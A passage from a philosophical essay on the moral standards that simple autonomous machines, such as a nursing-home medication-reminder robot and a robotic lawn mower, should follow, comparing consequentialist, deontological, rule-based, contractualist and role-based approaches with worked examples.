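The remaining arguments matter less for simple machines, since a reminder robot need not be morally better than a nurse or make discoveries about ethics. Some machine ethicists hope that robots will be morally better than people because they are impartial and never tire. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that this presupposes moral truths by which to judge the robots, that good judgement may require emotions, and that people who leave moral decisions to machines may lose the skill of making them. Formosa and Ryan answer that a self-driving car can consider the options in a crash while a human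 driver can only react, which is an improvement whether or not there are objective moral truths. They do treat the possible loss of moral skill as a serious reason for caution. Another hope is that building moral machines will teach people about ethics. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins doubt this because emotion and circumstance shape human moral judgement more than theory does. Formosa and Ryan point to a previously unstated principle of medical ethics that the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson say they extracted from experts' judgements by machine learning.

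Van Wynsberghe and Robbins end by calling for a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills. The moratorium would not cover a robot with a fixed rule for refusals if the manufacturer didn't claim that it could reason about ethics, but somebody would still have to write the rule.

### The same standard as a nurse

Whoever writes the robot's moral standard could start from what a good nurse should do. The main argument for this is that moral standards largely exist to protect people like Mrs Novak, who is just as vulnerable whoever brings her tablet. If a nurse may not trick her into swallowing it, the nursing home may not have a robot trick her either, even if the robot can't understand why. *Three Risks That Caution Against a Premature Implementation of Artificial Moral Agents* reports Beavers's definition of a moral agent as anything that does the right thing,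 "however determined", which fits this view well.

The method a machine uses to choose an action can be simpler than the moral standard behind it. Formosa and Ryan imagine a self-driving car that can't avoid a crash, so it counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the smaller number. The standard behind this is that the right action produces the most happiness overall, but the car only counts people. They call this simplistic. It would go wrong if, for example, the car had to either bruise two people or kill one. Philosophers would say that the car's decision procedure differs from the criterion of rightness. Its designers can use the criterion to criticise the procedure, whereas without it they could say only that the car had counted correctly.

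A nurse should consider how much Mrs Novak needs the tablet and whether she understands what she is refusing. The robot's method might be to ask again after half an hour and then call the nurse. That method is good if it usually leads to what a good nurse would have done, and bad if it makes Mrs Novak give in just to get some peace.

This view is hard to reconcile with moral theories that assess the agent's reasons as well as her behaviour, most clearly virtue ethics. *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* argues that an artificial agent might behave just like a virtuous person and still fail to act for the right reasons, because it doesn't experience situations as calling for anything. Functionalists would reply that anything that acts like a moral agent is one. *Moral zombies* answers that designers may never build a machine that fully matches human moral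 behaviour. The reminder robot plainly doesn't match it. A virtue ethicist could still require the robot to do what a kind nurse would do, without requiring it to be kind. That seems enough for Mrs Novak, although it is a slightly different standard from the one virtue ethics sets for people.

Nurses and philosophers also disagree among themselves about what the ordinary standard requires. Formosa and Ryan admit this, but point out that people already make moral decisions despite such disagreements and that medical ethics has a fairly broad consensus to draw on. Most people who share that consensus would let a competent adult refuse a tablet, though they might disagree about how often to ask her.

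### Do human duties bind a robot?

Charisi and colleagues asked what happens to a moral theory when a lesser agent replaces a full one. Objections to the theory can disappear. Grau (2009), in *There is no ‘I’ in ‘Robot’*, an expanded version of a 2006 article, uses the film *I, Robot* to examine this for utilitarianism. In the film, a robot can try to rescue either the detective Del Spooner, with a 45% chance of success, or a drowning girl, with 11%. It rescues Spooner, who never forgives robots for that choice.

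Grau considers whether the robot was simply a bad utilitarian, since the girl had more of her life ahead of her. A utilitarian robot should have tried to save her if her survival was worth more than about 4.1 times Spooner's (45 divided by 11). But Grau thinks Spooner is angry because the robot calculated at all.

Bernard Williams had made a similar complaint about human utilitarians. He argued that a man who can save either his wife or a stranger should save his wife because she is his wife. If he also needs the thought that morality permits husbands to do so, he has "one thought too many". Williams believed that impartial theories cut people off from the attachments that make their lives their own. Grau finds the objection powerful for humans but much weaker for robots, because a robot need not have any attachments. He suggests that it might be wrong to give a robot attachments if it would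 then have to suppress them to act morally.

A nurse in a nursing home may be entitled, at the end of a twelve-hour shift, to leave a resident until the morning, because the nurse has a life outside work. A robot has no such life, so a standard for robots can leave out the allowances that human morality makes for the agent's own life.

A moral standard for a simple machine must include protections for other people. John Rawls objected that utilitarians ignore the distinction between persons, because they let gains for some make up for the suffering of others. A doctor who kills one patient and uses his organs to save five violates that patient's rights, and Grau says it makes no difference whether the doctor is a robot. He therefore rejects robots that treat humans as a utilitarian would. He would let robots without individual identities treat one another that way, so a nursing-home robot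 might wreck one robot to save two others, but it could not drug a resident to give the nurses more time for everyone else.

Talbot, Jenkins and Purves (2017) disagree. In *When Robots Should Do the Wrong Thing*, they argue that deontological duties don't apply to robots' actions, because robots aren't the kind of agents those duties bind. They conclude that robots should act like consequentialists, even if consequentialism is false. On this view, a robot that drugs one patient to help five doesn't violate that patient's rights, though a nurse who did the same would, just as a falling roof tile doesn't violate the rights of the person it hits.

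They add that it can still be wrong to build such a robot, because its designers are agents and have the usual duties. They also argue that designers who are uncertain about morality may sometimes be permitted, or even obliged, to build robots that follow a moral view the designers believe is false.

The main question is whether a prohibition on drugging people without consent is about the agent or the victim. Grau seems right that Mrs Novak has the same complaint in either case. But her complaint has to be against someone, and the robot is a poor candidate. If it is against the people who built the robot and put it in her room, their duties protect her even if the robot has none. In that case, the two positions lead to much the same design for a simple machine, whose responses people choose in advance.

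The philosopher Seumas Miller makes a related argument about jobs. Institutional duties often depend on moral ones, so a robot that isn't a moral agent faces a barrier to having either. The reminder robot can do part of a nurse's work, but on this argument it can't take over her duties.

### Asimov's laws as a theory for robots

Robohub's *Asimov’s laws of robotics are not the moral guidelines they appear to be* notes that a human can't break the three laws, since they apply only to robots. This is awkward when a person controls the robot. If an operator uses a military drone to kill attackers and save fellow citizens, the drone both follows and breaks the law against harming humans, and the laws don't cover the operator.

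The laws also lead to a bad result in the nursing home. Mrs Novak's "no" is an order, but the robot's duty to keep her from harm overrides its duty to obey. If missing the tablet would harm her, the robot has to disregard her refusal, and perhaps crush the tablet into her porridge. The laws therefore always rank health above autonomy. Designers could avoid this by not counting a risk as harm when a competent adult has accepted it, but they would then be settling the hard question themselves, without guidance from the laws.

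Van Wynsberghe and Robbins read Asimov's stories as showing that resolving conflicts between the principles takes experience, wisdom and intuition. The film *I, Robot* adds a problem of interpretation. Its central computer, VIKI, interprets the first law as protecting humanity as a whole and concludes that robots must restrict people's freedom and harm some people to save the rest. Grau notes that nothing in the film suggests she has calculated wrongly.

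Susan Leigh Anderson makes a different criticism in *Asimov's "Three Laws of Robotics" and Machine Metaethics*. She discusses Asimov's story "The Bicentennial Man", in which bullies plan to order a robot called Andrew to take himself apart. He would have to do it, because the laws rank obedience above self-preservation. If Andrew has moral standing, a law that lets people treat him like this is unjust. But Anderson argues that the laws are unsatisfactory even if he has none. She borrows from Immanuel Kant, who thought that people have no duties to animals but should still treat them kindly, because cruelty to animals makes people crueller to one another. Cruelty to robots could have the same effect.

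This argument is good for Andrew, who talks and looks like a person, but weaker for a pill tray on wheels. It also concerns how people should treat robots, whereas the objection that matters to Mrs Novak is that the laws would have the robot override her.

### Who ranks health against autonomy?

A designer who wants to avoid Asimov's ranking has to choose another. Suppose she gives each missed dose a harm score from 0 to 10, with 1 for a vitamin pill, 3 for a blood-pressure tablet and 9 for insulin. She lets the scores add up over successive days, and sets the value of respecting a refusal at 5. The robot accepts a refusal unless the harm score is higher than that, in which case it calls a nurse. These numbers are invented, but they show where the choice lies:

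| Value of respecting a refusal | Vitamin pill | Blood-pressure tablet | Insulin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Calls on day 3 | Calls on day 1 | Calls on day 1 |
| 5 | Calls on day 6 | Calls on day 2 | Calls on day 1 |
| 8 | Calls on day 9 | Calls on day 3 | Calls on day 1 |

The robot does the arithmetic for each patient, so in a sense it decides when to call, but the designer decided how much a refusal counts. If she changes the 5 to a 2, the nurse visits Mrs Novak on the first morning instead of the second, although nothing about Mrs Novak has changed.

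Other designs also leave the general ranking to people. Charisi and colleagues describe a system in which the designers give the machine a complete ranking of principles, such as "do no harm" and "do not damage property", and the machine picks the least unethical action by that ranking. Other components supply the information about which principles an action would violate. The Andersons' robot EthEl, which Formosa and Ryan offer as an example of a machine that can handle refused medication, takes guidance from expert judgement. The experts did much of the ranking, though the robot applies it to patients they never met.

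Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, think intuitions are a poor basis for machine ethics because they can conflict. They instead derive principles from the conditions an agent's reasons must meet to be coherent, and claim that this better explains when to respect autonomy. Even if they are right, the robot would only be given principles that people had derived.

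Calling a rule a safety requirement doesn't spare the designer a moral choice. She might write in the specification that no patient shall miss two doses in a row, which an engineer could test in the same way as a maximum battery temperature. But a patient who wants to stop taking her tablets can't do so without breaching the specification, so the designer has ranked the patient's health above her wishes from the second missed dose onwards. A rule that allowed ten missed doses would be a different ranking and just as easy to test.

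Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could accept this. They insist that ethics is not reducible to safety, and they object to the claim that the machine should do the moral reasoning. They are right that a robot with a fixed rule does no moral reasoning. But the people who write the rule do need to reason morally, and they need some standard to reason from. Hutler, Rieder and colleagues (2023), in *Designing robots that do no harm*, use "Ethics for Robots" to mean the rules that robots themselves ought to follow, as distinct from questions about robots' effects and uses. An engineer who prefers to talk only about safety still has to write such rules for Mrs Novak's robot, and she is more likely to write bad ones if she believes they involve no moral choice.

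### Does "ought implies can" lower the standard?

Many philosophers hold that nobody has a duty to do what they can't do ("ought implies can"). This seems to support a lower standard for a limited machine. Suppose Mrs Novak refuses her tablet because her daughter already gave her one at breakfast. The robot can't find this out, so it asks again, and Mrs Novak, a little confused by now, takes a second tablet. Did the robot act wrongly?

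If a nurse had made the same mistake, one could say that she did the right thing given what she could have known, or that she did the wrong thing but had an excuse. An excuse matters little for the robot, because nobody would blame it anyway. Judging the robot by what it could have known would allow a manufacturer to improve its moral record by removing its camera, because fewer mistakes would count against a robot that can detect less.

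The principle applies to agents, and the people responsible for the robot can do far more than the robot can. They can give relatives a way to record doses, or have a nurse check before the robot offers a tablet again. They can also decide not to use the robot for this patient. Someone who knowingly drives a car with bad brakes can't defend herself by saying she was unable to stop. In the same way, the robot's limits don't excuse a nursing home that knew about them.

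Van Wynsberghe and Robbins's therapy dog is a useful comparison for such a machine. Nobody expects a dog to understand that old people have brittle bones. The residents can still expect not to be knocked over, so the care home chooses a calm dog and keeps it away from the stairs. The dog's limits affect how the home protects the residents and may be a reason not to have a dog, but they don't make an injury to a resident more acceptable.

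The robot's limits affect which rules are worth giving it. "Respect informed refusals" is a sensible instruction for a nurse, but it is useless to a robot that can't tell whether a refusal is informed. The robot can follow the rule "After a refusal, don't offer the tablet again until a nurse has confirmed the dose." That rule would have prevented the second tablet, but it would also have required the robot to tell a nurse about every refusal, including those that Mrs Novak would rather have kept to herself.

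## Justifying a small set of rules by a complete moral theory

Suppose a robot mower's heat sensor can't distinguish a hedgehog from a sun-warmed stone, and its manufacturer has programmed it to stop for anything warm. The mower will often stop for stones, but the rule is still defensible if a good moral theory would recommend it for a machine with that limitation. On this approach, the manufacturer needs the complete theory to justify the rule, but the mower can follow the rule without it.

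### What makes an act right, and how to choose one

The approach depends on the distinction between a criterion of rightness, which is what makes an act right, and a decision procedure, which is how an agent chooses. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, used this distinction to defend act utilitarianism, the theory that an act is right if no alternative would produce more well-being. Critics had objected that people run into practical difficulties, or even paradoxes, when they try to apply the theory to real situations. Bales replied that the critics had confused the criterion with the decision procedure. Act utilitarianism could be true even if it were a very poor way to make decisions.

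Brad Hooker's *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics* (2020) explains why nearly all consequentialists recommend rules as a decision procedure. The obvious alternative is to calculate expected value, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. An act with a 40% chance of doing 5 units of good and a 60% chance of doing 3 units of harm has an expected value of 2 − 1.8 = 0.2. To choose this way, people would have to know all their options and the value and probability of every possible consequence.

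Finding these things out can take more time and effort than it is worth. Hooker imagines spending months choosing between two cheap bicycles while losing 45 minutes every working day by walking. People also miscalculate, especially in a hurry, and tend to underestimate the harm they do to others. If everyone stole or broke promises whenever they calculated that it was for the best, nobody could trust anybody.

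The mower has at least as little information as people do, and at least as little time to use it. It has no self-interest to bias it, but its manufacturer does, and might program it to give too much weight to finishing the lawn. A simple rule is also easier for other people to trust. A neighbour whose guinea pig sometimes escapes can rely on a mower that stops for anything warm, but not on one that compares the value of the guinea pig with that of a mown lawn.

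Hooker also counts the difficulty of teaching a rule against it. People struggle to learn many rules or very complicated ones, and they resist rules that demand great sacrifices for strangers. A mower has neither problem, so rules for machines could be more numerous and more demanding than rules for people, as long as somebody can write and test them.

### Hare's two levels

In *Moral Thinking*, the philosopher R. M. Hare (1981) divided moral thinking into two levels. At the intuitive level, people follow general principles, such as not stealing, that they mostly learned as children. At the critical level, they reason as utilitarians, with impartial sympathy for everyone affected, to settle conflicts between principles and decide which principles to have. Hare described an "archangel" who thinks only critically and a "prole" who thinks only intuitively, while real people do some of each.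 Eggleston (2014), in *Act utilitarianism*, classes views like Hare's as indirect utilitarianism.

With a simple machine, the two levels of thinking can be split between designer and machine. The designer does the critical thinking, perhaps over several months, considering hedgehogs, stones and the owner's wish to have the lawn finished. The mower then follows the resulting rule in a fraction of a second.

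Both the designer and the mower are worse placed than this comparison suggests. An archangel would know how many hedgehogs visit each garden, but the designer has to guess, and she works for a company that wants to sell mowers. The mower, unlike an ordinary person following principles, can't stop and think when something seems wrong. Wikipedia's *Two-level utilitarianism* lists situations in which Hare thought critical thinking necessary, including conflicts between principles and cases so unusual that the principles may not fit. If the mower must stop for anything warm but must never stop on the driveway, its rules conflict when something warm is on the driveway. The designer has to settle this in advance or have the mower call someone.

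*Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2025) describes a version of the two-level view in which an agent normally follows rules but calculates consequences when no rule fits. This may suit a capable machine, but it is a bad approach for a mower because its predictions are probably least reliable in unfamiliar situations.

One objection to Hare is that his two-level theory weakens people's commitment to their principles. Someone who thinks of honesty as merely a useful rule may lie when lying seems more useful. The mower can't make this kind of exception because its program doesn't include the reasons for its rule, but its owner can be tempted to make one if there is a button to override the rule.

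### Hooker's rule consequentialism

Hooker gives rules a larger role. Under his rule consequentialism, an act is wrong if, and because, it is forbidden by the code of rules that would have the greatest expected value if people generally accepted it. The idea goes back at least to 1712, when George Berkeley wrote that rules should aim at the good of mankind but that "our practice must be always shaped immediately by the rule" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism*).

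Hare uses rules only as part of the decision procedure, while Hooker also makes them part of the criterion of rightness. Suppose your boss asks whether you left work early yesterday. You did, and the truth will annoy her, but no one would ever discover a lie. Act consequentialists want people to be disposed to tell the truth, but they have to say that telling it here is wrong. Hooker says it is right, because the best rules require it. He finds it very counterintuitive that act consequentialists can condemn, and perhaps even blame, someone for an act she chose by the method they recommend.

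Hare and Hooker could agree on the mower's rule and still disagree about whether a particular act was right. Suppose the mower stops for a stone and then rain leaves the lawn half cut. Judged by its actual consequences, stopping was wrong, even though the rule was good. If Hooker's theory applied to mowers, stopping would have been right. The disagreement matters less for mowers than for people because we don't blame mowers for what they do.

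Act consequentialists look for the procedure that would be best for each agent, so two people may end up with different rules, whereas rule consequentialists look for one code for everybody. Similarly, a manufacturer of robotic mowers can adjust the rule to each garden or sell every customer the same one.

### When a rule beats judging each case

A rule is better than judging case by case if its expected loss from errors and delays is lower. The number of errors alone is a poor guide. Hooker compares a procedure that leads to 990 ideal acts and 10 disasters with one that leads to 1,000 acts, all slightly worse than ideal. The second may well be better.

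Here is an invented example for the mower. Over one summer it meets 100 warm objects, 50 stones and 50 animals. Following the fixed rule, it makes 50 needless stops and misses one animal, which its sensor fails to detect. A second mower uses a camera to judge each object separately. It makes only 10 needless stops but misses three animals. If a needless stop costs 1 and harm to an animal costs h, the losses are:

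fixed rule: 50 + h

case-by-case judgement: 10 + 3h

The rule is better when 50 + h is less than 10 + 3h, that is, when h is greater than 20. The rule leads to 51 mistakes and judgement to only 13, but anyone who thinks injuring an animal is worse than 20 needless stops should prefer the rule. Most people probably would prefer it if a needless stop delays the mowing by only a minute.

Judging also takes time. If the delay from each of the 100 judgements is a tenth as bad as a needless stop, the loss from judgement rises by 10, and the rule is better whenever h is greater than 15.

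The result also depends on the garden. Ignoring the delay again, and assuming that the number of missed animals rises in proportion to the number present, the comparison looks like this:

| Animals in the garden | Loss with the rule | Loss with judgement | Rule is better if h is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as many | 50 + 0.5h | 10 + 1.5h | 40 |
| As in the example | 50 + h | 10 + 3h | 20 |
| Twice as many | 50 + 2h | 10 + 6h | 10 |

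If h is 30, the rule is right for the garden in the example but wrong for one with half as many animals. Hare's approach would favour giving the mowers in these two gardens different programs. Hooker's would favour a common rule, which lets neighbours know what to expect, although a common rule can depend on the number of animals.

A manufacturer should be careful with such small numbers. If the two methods were equally good and there were four misses in total, a split of three to one or worse would happen by chance about five times in eight. The comparison can also go out of date. If a better camera reduced judgement's misses from three to one and needless stops stayed at 10, judgement would be better however much an animal's life counted.

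### Resource-bounded morality

Participants in the 2016 Dagstuhl seminar on moral machines discussed whether morality needs a general theory of such trade-offs. Fisher, List and colleagues report in *Engineering Moral Machines* that the computer scientist Joseph Halpern pointed out that a theory for machines can't assume complete information or unlimited computing power. Psychologists and economists have studied how agents with these limits make decisions, under the name "bounded rationality", but the participants knew of no equally developed "resource-bounded morality". They asked whether such agents might do better by following rules, duties or virtues than by trying to find the best outcome, but left the question open, noting that utilitarians can also optimise within limits.

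*Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2013) offers two models of a limited agent. One subtracts from the agent's payoff for the computation it uses. Suppose someone wins $1,000 for saying correctly whether a number is prime, loses $1,000 for a wrong answer, and gets $1 for saying "pass". She may do best with a quick method that is usually right, passing if it takes too long. In the formal version, a correct answer is worth 10 and a pass is worth 1, but missing the deadline subtracts 10, so a late correct answer is worth 0, less than a prompt pass.

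A cruder rule would also do well in the dollar version. Only about one in 27 of the numbers below 2⁴⁰ (roughly a trillion) is prime, so someone who always said "not prime" to numbers picked at random from that range would win about $925 each time on average without calculating anything, but would get every prime wrong. Similarly, a mower that never stopped for warm objects would usually be right in a garden where nearly all of them were stones. Whether its rule was any good would depend on how bad it is to hit the occasional hedgehog.

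The other model limits the agent's memory. The agent repeatedly chooses between a safe action, which yields 0, and a risky one, which yields 1 in good conditions and −1 in bad ones. Conditions occasionally change without warning, and the agent gets evidence about them only when it takes the risky action. Halpern and colleagues tested a simple machine that ignores weak evidence, raises its confidence level after a strong good sign, and lowers it after a strong bad one. When the level reaches zero, the machine switches to the safe action, but it occasionally tries the risky one again. With five internal states, it averaged more than 0.4 per round, while an agent that always knew the conditions could average at most 0.5. With two states, it still averaged more than 0.15.

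This is encouraging for simple machines, since a few states and a sensible rule achieved over 80% of what perfect knowledge could. But the models are about decisions in general, and they take the payoffs as given, whereas people may disagree about the value of h for the mower.

### Ethical theories as strategies for limited agents

Kanwal and colleagues take up something like the Dagstuhl question and treat the familiar ethical theories as different ways of saving effort. Each theory suits an agent that represents a certain number of parties and looks a certain distance ahead:

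| Theory | Parties considered | Looking ahead | How the agent saves effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | Many | Moderate | Simply adds up everyone's welfare |
| Deontology | A moderate number | Moderate | Skips forbidden plans |
| Virtue ethics | Very few | None | Acts from trained dispositions |
| Care ethics, which stresses close relationships | Those nearby | Moderate | Leaves out distant parties |

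The strategies also include contractualism, for agents that consider few parties but look far ahead. No theory is best in every case. On this account, a strategy is better if it leads to less moral regret, which is the value lost by using a limited method instead of an unlimited one.

In this scheme, the mower's rule is closer to virtue ethics than to the deontology it resembles, because the mower responds at once without comparing plans. Kanwal and colleagues' deontologist looks for the best plan that the rules allow. They point out that this gets harder as the agent considers more parties and more steps, until the rules may forbid every plan. A mower that must stay a metre away from anything warm might be unable to move on a crowded lawn.

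They call these descriptions "deliberately schematic", but a deontologist would object more to their model, which measures every strategy by total welfare over time and so treats a duty as only a shortcut to more welfare. An agent with unlimited resources wouldn't need the shortcut, yet most deontologists think people would still have duties if they could calculate perfectly. The model can therefore justify the mower's rule to a consequentialist, but it doesn't show that the other theories are strategies for the same goal.

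Szabo and Modgil suggest adjusting the weight given to each moral theory to suit the agent's circumstances. The starting weight is a credence, which is either a degree of confidence in the theory or the share of people who favour it. In their example, a small firefighting robot called FROBO is in a burning hospital, in a country under blockade, and can save either an unconscious patient or a stock of scarce insulin. A deontological rule requires it to save the person in immediate danger. Its utilitarian calculation favours the insulin, but depends on a hasty and mistaken prediction that the blockade will last.

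Suppose utilitarianism starts with a credence of 0.6 and deontology with 0.4. Because FROBO has little time and computing power, Szabo and Modgil multiply the utilitarian credence for the insulin room by 0.1, which gives 0.06. They leave the deontological credence at 0.4. Rescaled to sum to 1, these become about 0.13 and 0.87. The credences for the patient's room stay at 0.6 and 0.4, because FROBO can reliably predict that going there will save one person.

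In their example, the insulin room scores 1 under utilitarianism, the patient's room scores 3 under deontology, and all other scores are zero. The patient's room wins by 1.2 to 0.13 with the adjustment, but it would also have won without it, by 1.2 to 0.6. If the patient's room had scored only 1 under deontology, the insulin room would have won by 0.6 to 0.4 without the adjustment and lost by 0.4 to 0.13 with it.

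The method can also pick an option that neither theory favours. In another version of the example, both theories favour the insulin room, but FROBO goes to the patient because the scores are 2.61 and 2.2. This happens because the weights differ between the rooms, so the robot mostly compares one theory's score for one room with the other theory's score for the other room. Szabo and Modgil don't consider this a fault. They compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found in every group reverses when the groups are combined. They also don't claim that agents ought to use their formulas.

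Bales's distinction suggests a better way to understand the adjustment. A slow processor makes FROBO bad at utilitarian calculation, but doesn't make utilitarianism any less likely to be true. A machine has reason to rely less on an unreliable calculation even if the theory behind it is true. Rules can also be unreliable, and Szabo and Modgil would give them less weight in unfamiliar situations, such as when a rule against vehicles in a park would keep out an ambulance. A simple machine in an unfamiliar situation has both unreliable calculations and unreliable rules, so changing the weights won't give it a reliable answer.

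### Does the designer need a complete theory?

A designer who is supposed to approximate a complete moral theory may not have one. Fisher and colleagues say that nobody has completely formalised common-sense morality, let alone settled which theory is true. They also report that the philosopher Kai Spiekermann doubted that machines need a complete moral code, since people manage without one. People agree about clear cases, such as avoiding unnecessary suffering, and argue about the rest.

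This helps the mower's designer, who only has to know that injuring a hedgehog is worse than 20 needless stops, not whether it is as bad as 50 or 5,000. The reply works less well for the reminder robot in the nursing home, because reasonable people disagree about how much Mrs Novak's refusal should count, and small differences in that weight change when the robot calls a nurse. It also implies that the complete theory contributes less to justifying the rule than it seemed to. If everyone already agrees about the hedgehog, that agreement justifies the rule at least as much as utilitarianism does.

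Theories also disagree about what counts as a loss. A utilitarian counts an animal's suffering but thinks enough inconvenience can outweigh it. Someone who thinks no amount of convenience justifies killing a hedgehog would prefer the fixed rule to case-by-case judgement, but might reject both because the mower still hits one animal under the rule. She could instead ask the owner to mow only by day, when hedgehogs are usually asleep in their nests. The expected-loss test compares only the options someone has thought to include, so it could leave this one out.

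A designer can sometimes avoid the disagreement by checking whether every plausible theory puts h above 20. This may work for hedgehogs, but it probably won't work for the beetle on the carpet, because some people think a beetle feels nothing, which would make h close to zero.

She could instead average over the theories, but a theory she thinks is very unlikely can dominate the average if it treats a harm as bad enough. Suppose she is 99% sure that a beetle's death doesn't matter and gives 1% to the view that it is as bad as 10,000 needless stops. On average, the death is then as bad as 100 needless stops, so the fixed rule wins comfortably. Szabo and Modgil acknowledge this problem, known as fanaticism, and leave it for future research.

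### Rule worship

The philosopher J. J. C. Smart called it "rule worship" to keep a rule when breaking it would clearly be better. If the rule exists only because of its good consequences, it seems irrational to follow it when breaking it would have better ones. Some critics think this makes rule consequentialism incoherent.

Hooker answers that the incoherence would arise only if rule consequentialists began with an overriding commitment to produce the best consequences. He instead defends the theory because he thinks it gives an impartial principle that fits people's considered moral beliefs better than its rivals do, including the belief that one should usually keep a promise even when breaking it would do slightly more good. His code also contains an overriding rule to prevent disasters, so nobody has to let someone die to keep a minor promise. This rule is much weaker than a rule to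 do whatever is best, which would bring back the problems of calculation.

A mower can follow an overriding rule of this kind only if its sensors can detect the disaster. It could stop its blades whenever something as large as a child comes near, but it couldn't recognise that a neighbour had collapsed behind the hedge.

A follower of Hare can reply more simply that stopping for a stone is a mistake, but that the mower can't distinguish mistaken stops from necessary ones, and one built to try would injure more animals. The charge of rule worship applies to an agent that can detect when following the rule gives a worse result, and the mower can't.

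The designer sometimes can. Suppose the mower's records show that it stops every evening for the same warm stone. She could add an exception for warm objects that haven't moved for a week. But a sick hedgehog might also lie still for a long time, and the mower would then run over it. Until she has tested the exception, she has good reason to keep the rule and accept the needless stops. If tests show that the exception is safe and she still refuses to add it, Smart's accusation is fair.

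## Justifying a small set of rules by agreement, role or law

The designer of a robot mower may never find out which complete moral theory is true, but she still has to decide whether the mower may run at 10 p.m. It could finish the lawn before the rain, but it would annoy the neighbour and might hit a hedgehog. Instead of consulting a theory, she could ask what the people affected would agree to, what people expect of a mower, what the law requires or what the customer wants. It would then matter whose authority she relied on to set the rules.

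### Rules as stored agreements

Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, start from agreements that self-interested people join without deception or coercion, because each expects to do better than under their best alternative. Ideally, the parties would have perfect information and unlimited time to negotiate. Since they never do, Levine and colleagues want AI systems to approximate the agreement that would be reached under those conditions, with as much effort as the case deserves.

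There are two ways to save effort. A machine can simulate the bargaining, or reuse an old result, instead of bringing people together. The bargain can also cover many cases at once, by fixing how much each person's welfare counts or by adopting a rule. Combining these gives nine methods:

| What the bargain covers | People actually bargain | The machine simulates the bargain | The machine reuses an old result |
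|---|---|---|---|
| One case | Neighbours discuss tonight's mowing | Models everyone's interests and predicts the deal | Copies the decision from a similar case |
| How much each person's welfare counts | A public health body negotiates priorities | Infers how much an act would seem to value each person | Applies stored weights |
| A rule | A legislature passes a law | Imagines what would happen if everyone followed the rule | Applies the stored rule |

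A simple autonomous agent would nearly always apply a stored rule. The rule "No mowing after 8 p.m.", for example, stands in for the agreement the neighbours would probably reach if they discussed the matter every evening.

Levine and colleagues offer a formula for choosing a method, as one possibility among several. The machine should pick the method that maximises the expected value of:

(Δu₁ × Δu₂ × … × Δu_N) − C

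Each Δu is what one of the N affected parties gains compared with not cooperating, and C measures the resources the method uses, including computation and the effort of asking people. Multiplying the gains comes from John Nash's solution to bargaining problems and favours deals that benefit everyone. For example, gains of 6 and 6 give 36, while gains of 10 and 2 give 20.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the 8 p.m. rule is worth 3 to the owner and 3 to the neighbour, which makes 9. On an unusual evening, perhaps when the neighbour is away and a storm is coming, a special deal would be worth 5 and 3, which makes 15. Simulating the bargain costs 2 and always finds the best deal. If p is the probability that the evening is unusual, the expected values are:

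following the rule: 9

simulating the bargain: 9(1 − p) + 15p − 2 = 7 + 6p

Simulating is better when p is above one third. The machine should therefore follow the rule unless something suggests that the evening is unusual.

Nash's solution doesn't depend on the scale used for a person's gains, but the formula does, because it subtracts a computing cost. If the designer doubles the scale for the neighbour, the products become 18 and 30, and simulating is worthwhile when p is above one sixth, although nothing about the neighbour has changed. She has to decide how his gains compare with computing costs, because the agreement doesn't specify this.

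Levine and colleagues also tested whether language models could choose between rules and bargaining. They wrote 240 cases about AI agents, half easy and half hard. In the easy cases, breaking a rule slightly benefited only the rule-breaker, so rules and bargaining led to the same answer. In the hard cases, breaking the rule benefited everyone, including the person the rule normally protects, who would presumably have consented. In one scenario, an agent considers opening a colleague's protected file when it can't reach the colleague to ask.

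The researchers prompted four models in four ways: to answer directly, apply rules, simulate a negotiation, or choose between rules and negotiation based on how unusual the case was and how much was at stake. Applying rules took little computation and worked well on easy cases, but often failed on hard ones. Simulated negotiation was almost perfect on both but produced the longest outputs. Models that chose their method came in between, mostly using rules for easy cases and simulating negotiation more often for hard ones. The smallest model seemed to benefit most from choosing.

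The researchers wrote the correct answers themselves and defined them by the ideal agreement that a simulated negotiation tries to find. The near-perfect score therefore shows that the models can carry out the method, but it can't show that the method leads to right actions.

A mower can't simulate a negotiation, so its designer has to choose the rule in advance and accept that the rule will sometimes be wrong. Levine and colleagues describe a town that bans noise after 10 p.m., where all the neighbours have agreed to a loud New Year's Eve party. A system that knew about the agreement and understood the purpose of the ban could justify an exception. A police officer who hadn't heard about the agreement would reasonably enforce the ban, and the mower, like that officer, never knows about such agreements.

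A stored agreement also depends on who counts as a party to it, which the designer must decide before she can use Nash's formula. The formula multiplies the parties' gains, so every party has something close to a veto, because a single gain of zero makes the whole product zero. If she includes the hedgehog, and evening mowing leaves it no better off than it would be without an agreement, no benefit to the humans can make up for that. If she leaves it out, its death has no weight in the calculation.

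An agreement protects people with poor alternatives badly, even if it includes them. Mrs Novak, the nursing-home resident who refused her tablet, may have nobody else to bring her medicine. She would then be better off under almost any rule than with no help, even a rule that lets the robot pester her every ten minutes. The designer could require a fair starting point for the bargain, but would then need a view about fairness before there was any agreement.

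Most of these agreements never happened. A neighbour who complains about the mower never agreed to its rule, so he isn't breaking a promise. At most, the designer can tell him that he has good reasons to accept the rule, and he may point out something she overlooked. Levine and colleagues want systems to return to fuller methods and replace a stored rule when circumstances change. A mower's manufacturer would have to do this and send out an update.

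### The norms of a role

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that an AI system should meet the norms of its social role instead of trying to satisfy the preferences of its user or of humanity. The same person has different obligations as a parent and as an employee, and machines with different jobs could have different standards. They class robot vacuum cleaners as tools with a local scope, which do limited computation and can't represent themselves or the wider world. For such systems, they want people to work out suitable criteria task by task.

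They think that developers already do something like this with chatbots. Companies train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and often describe this as matching human preferences. But the raters mostly judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful rather than whether they personally like it, much as someone might call a knife good because it is sharp.

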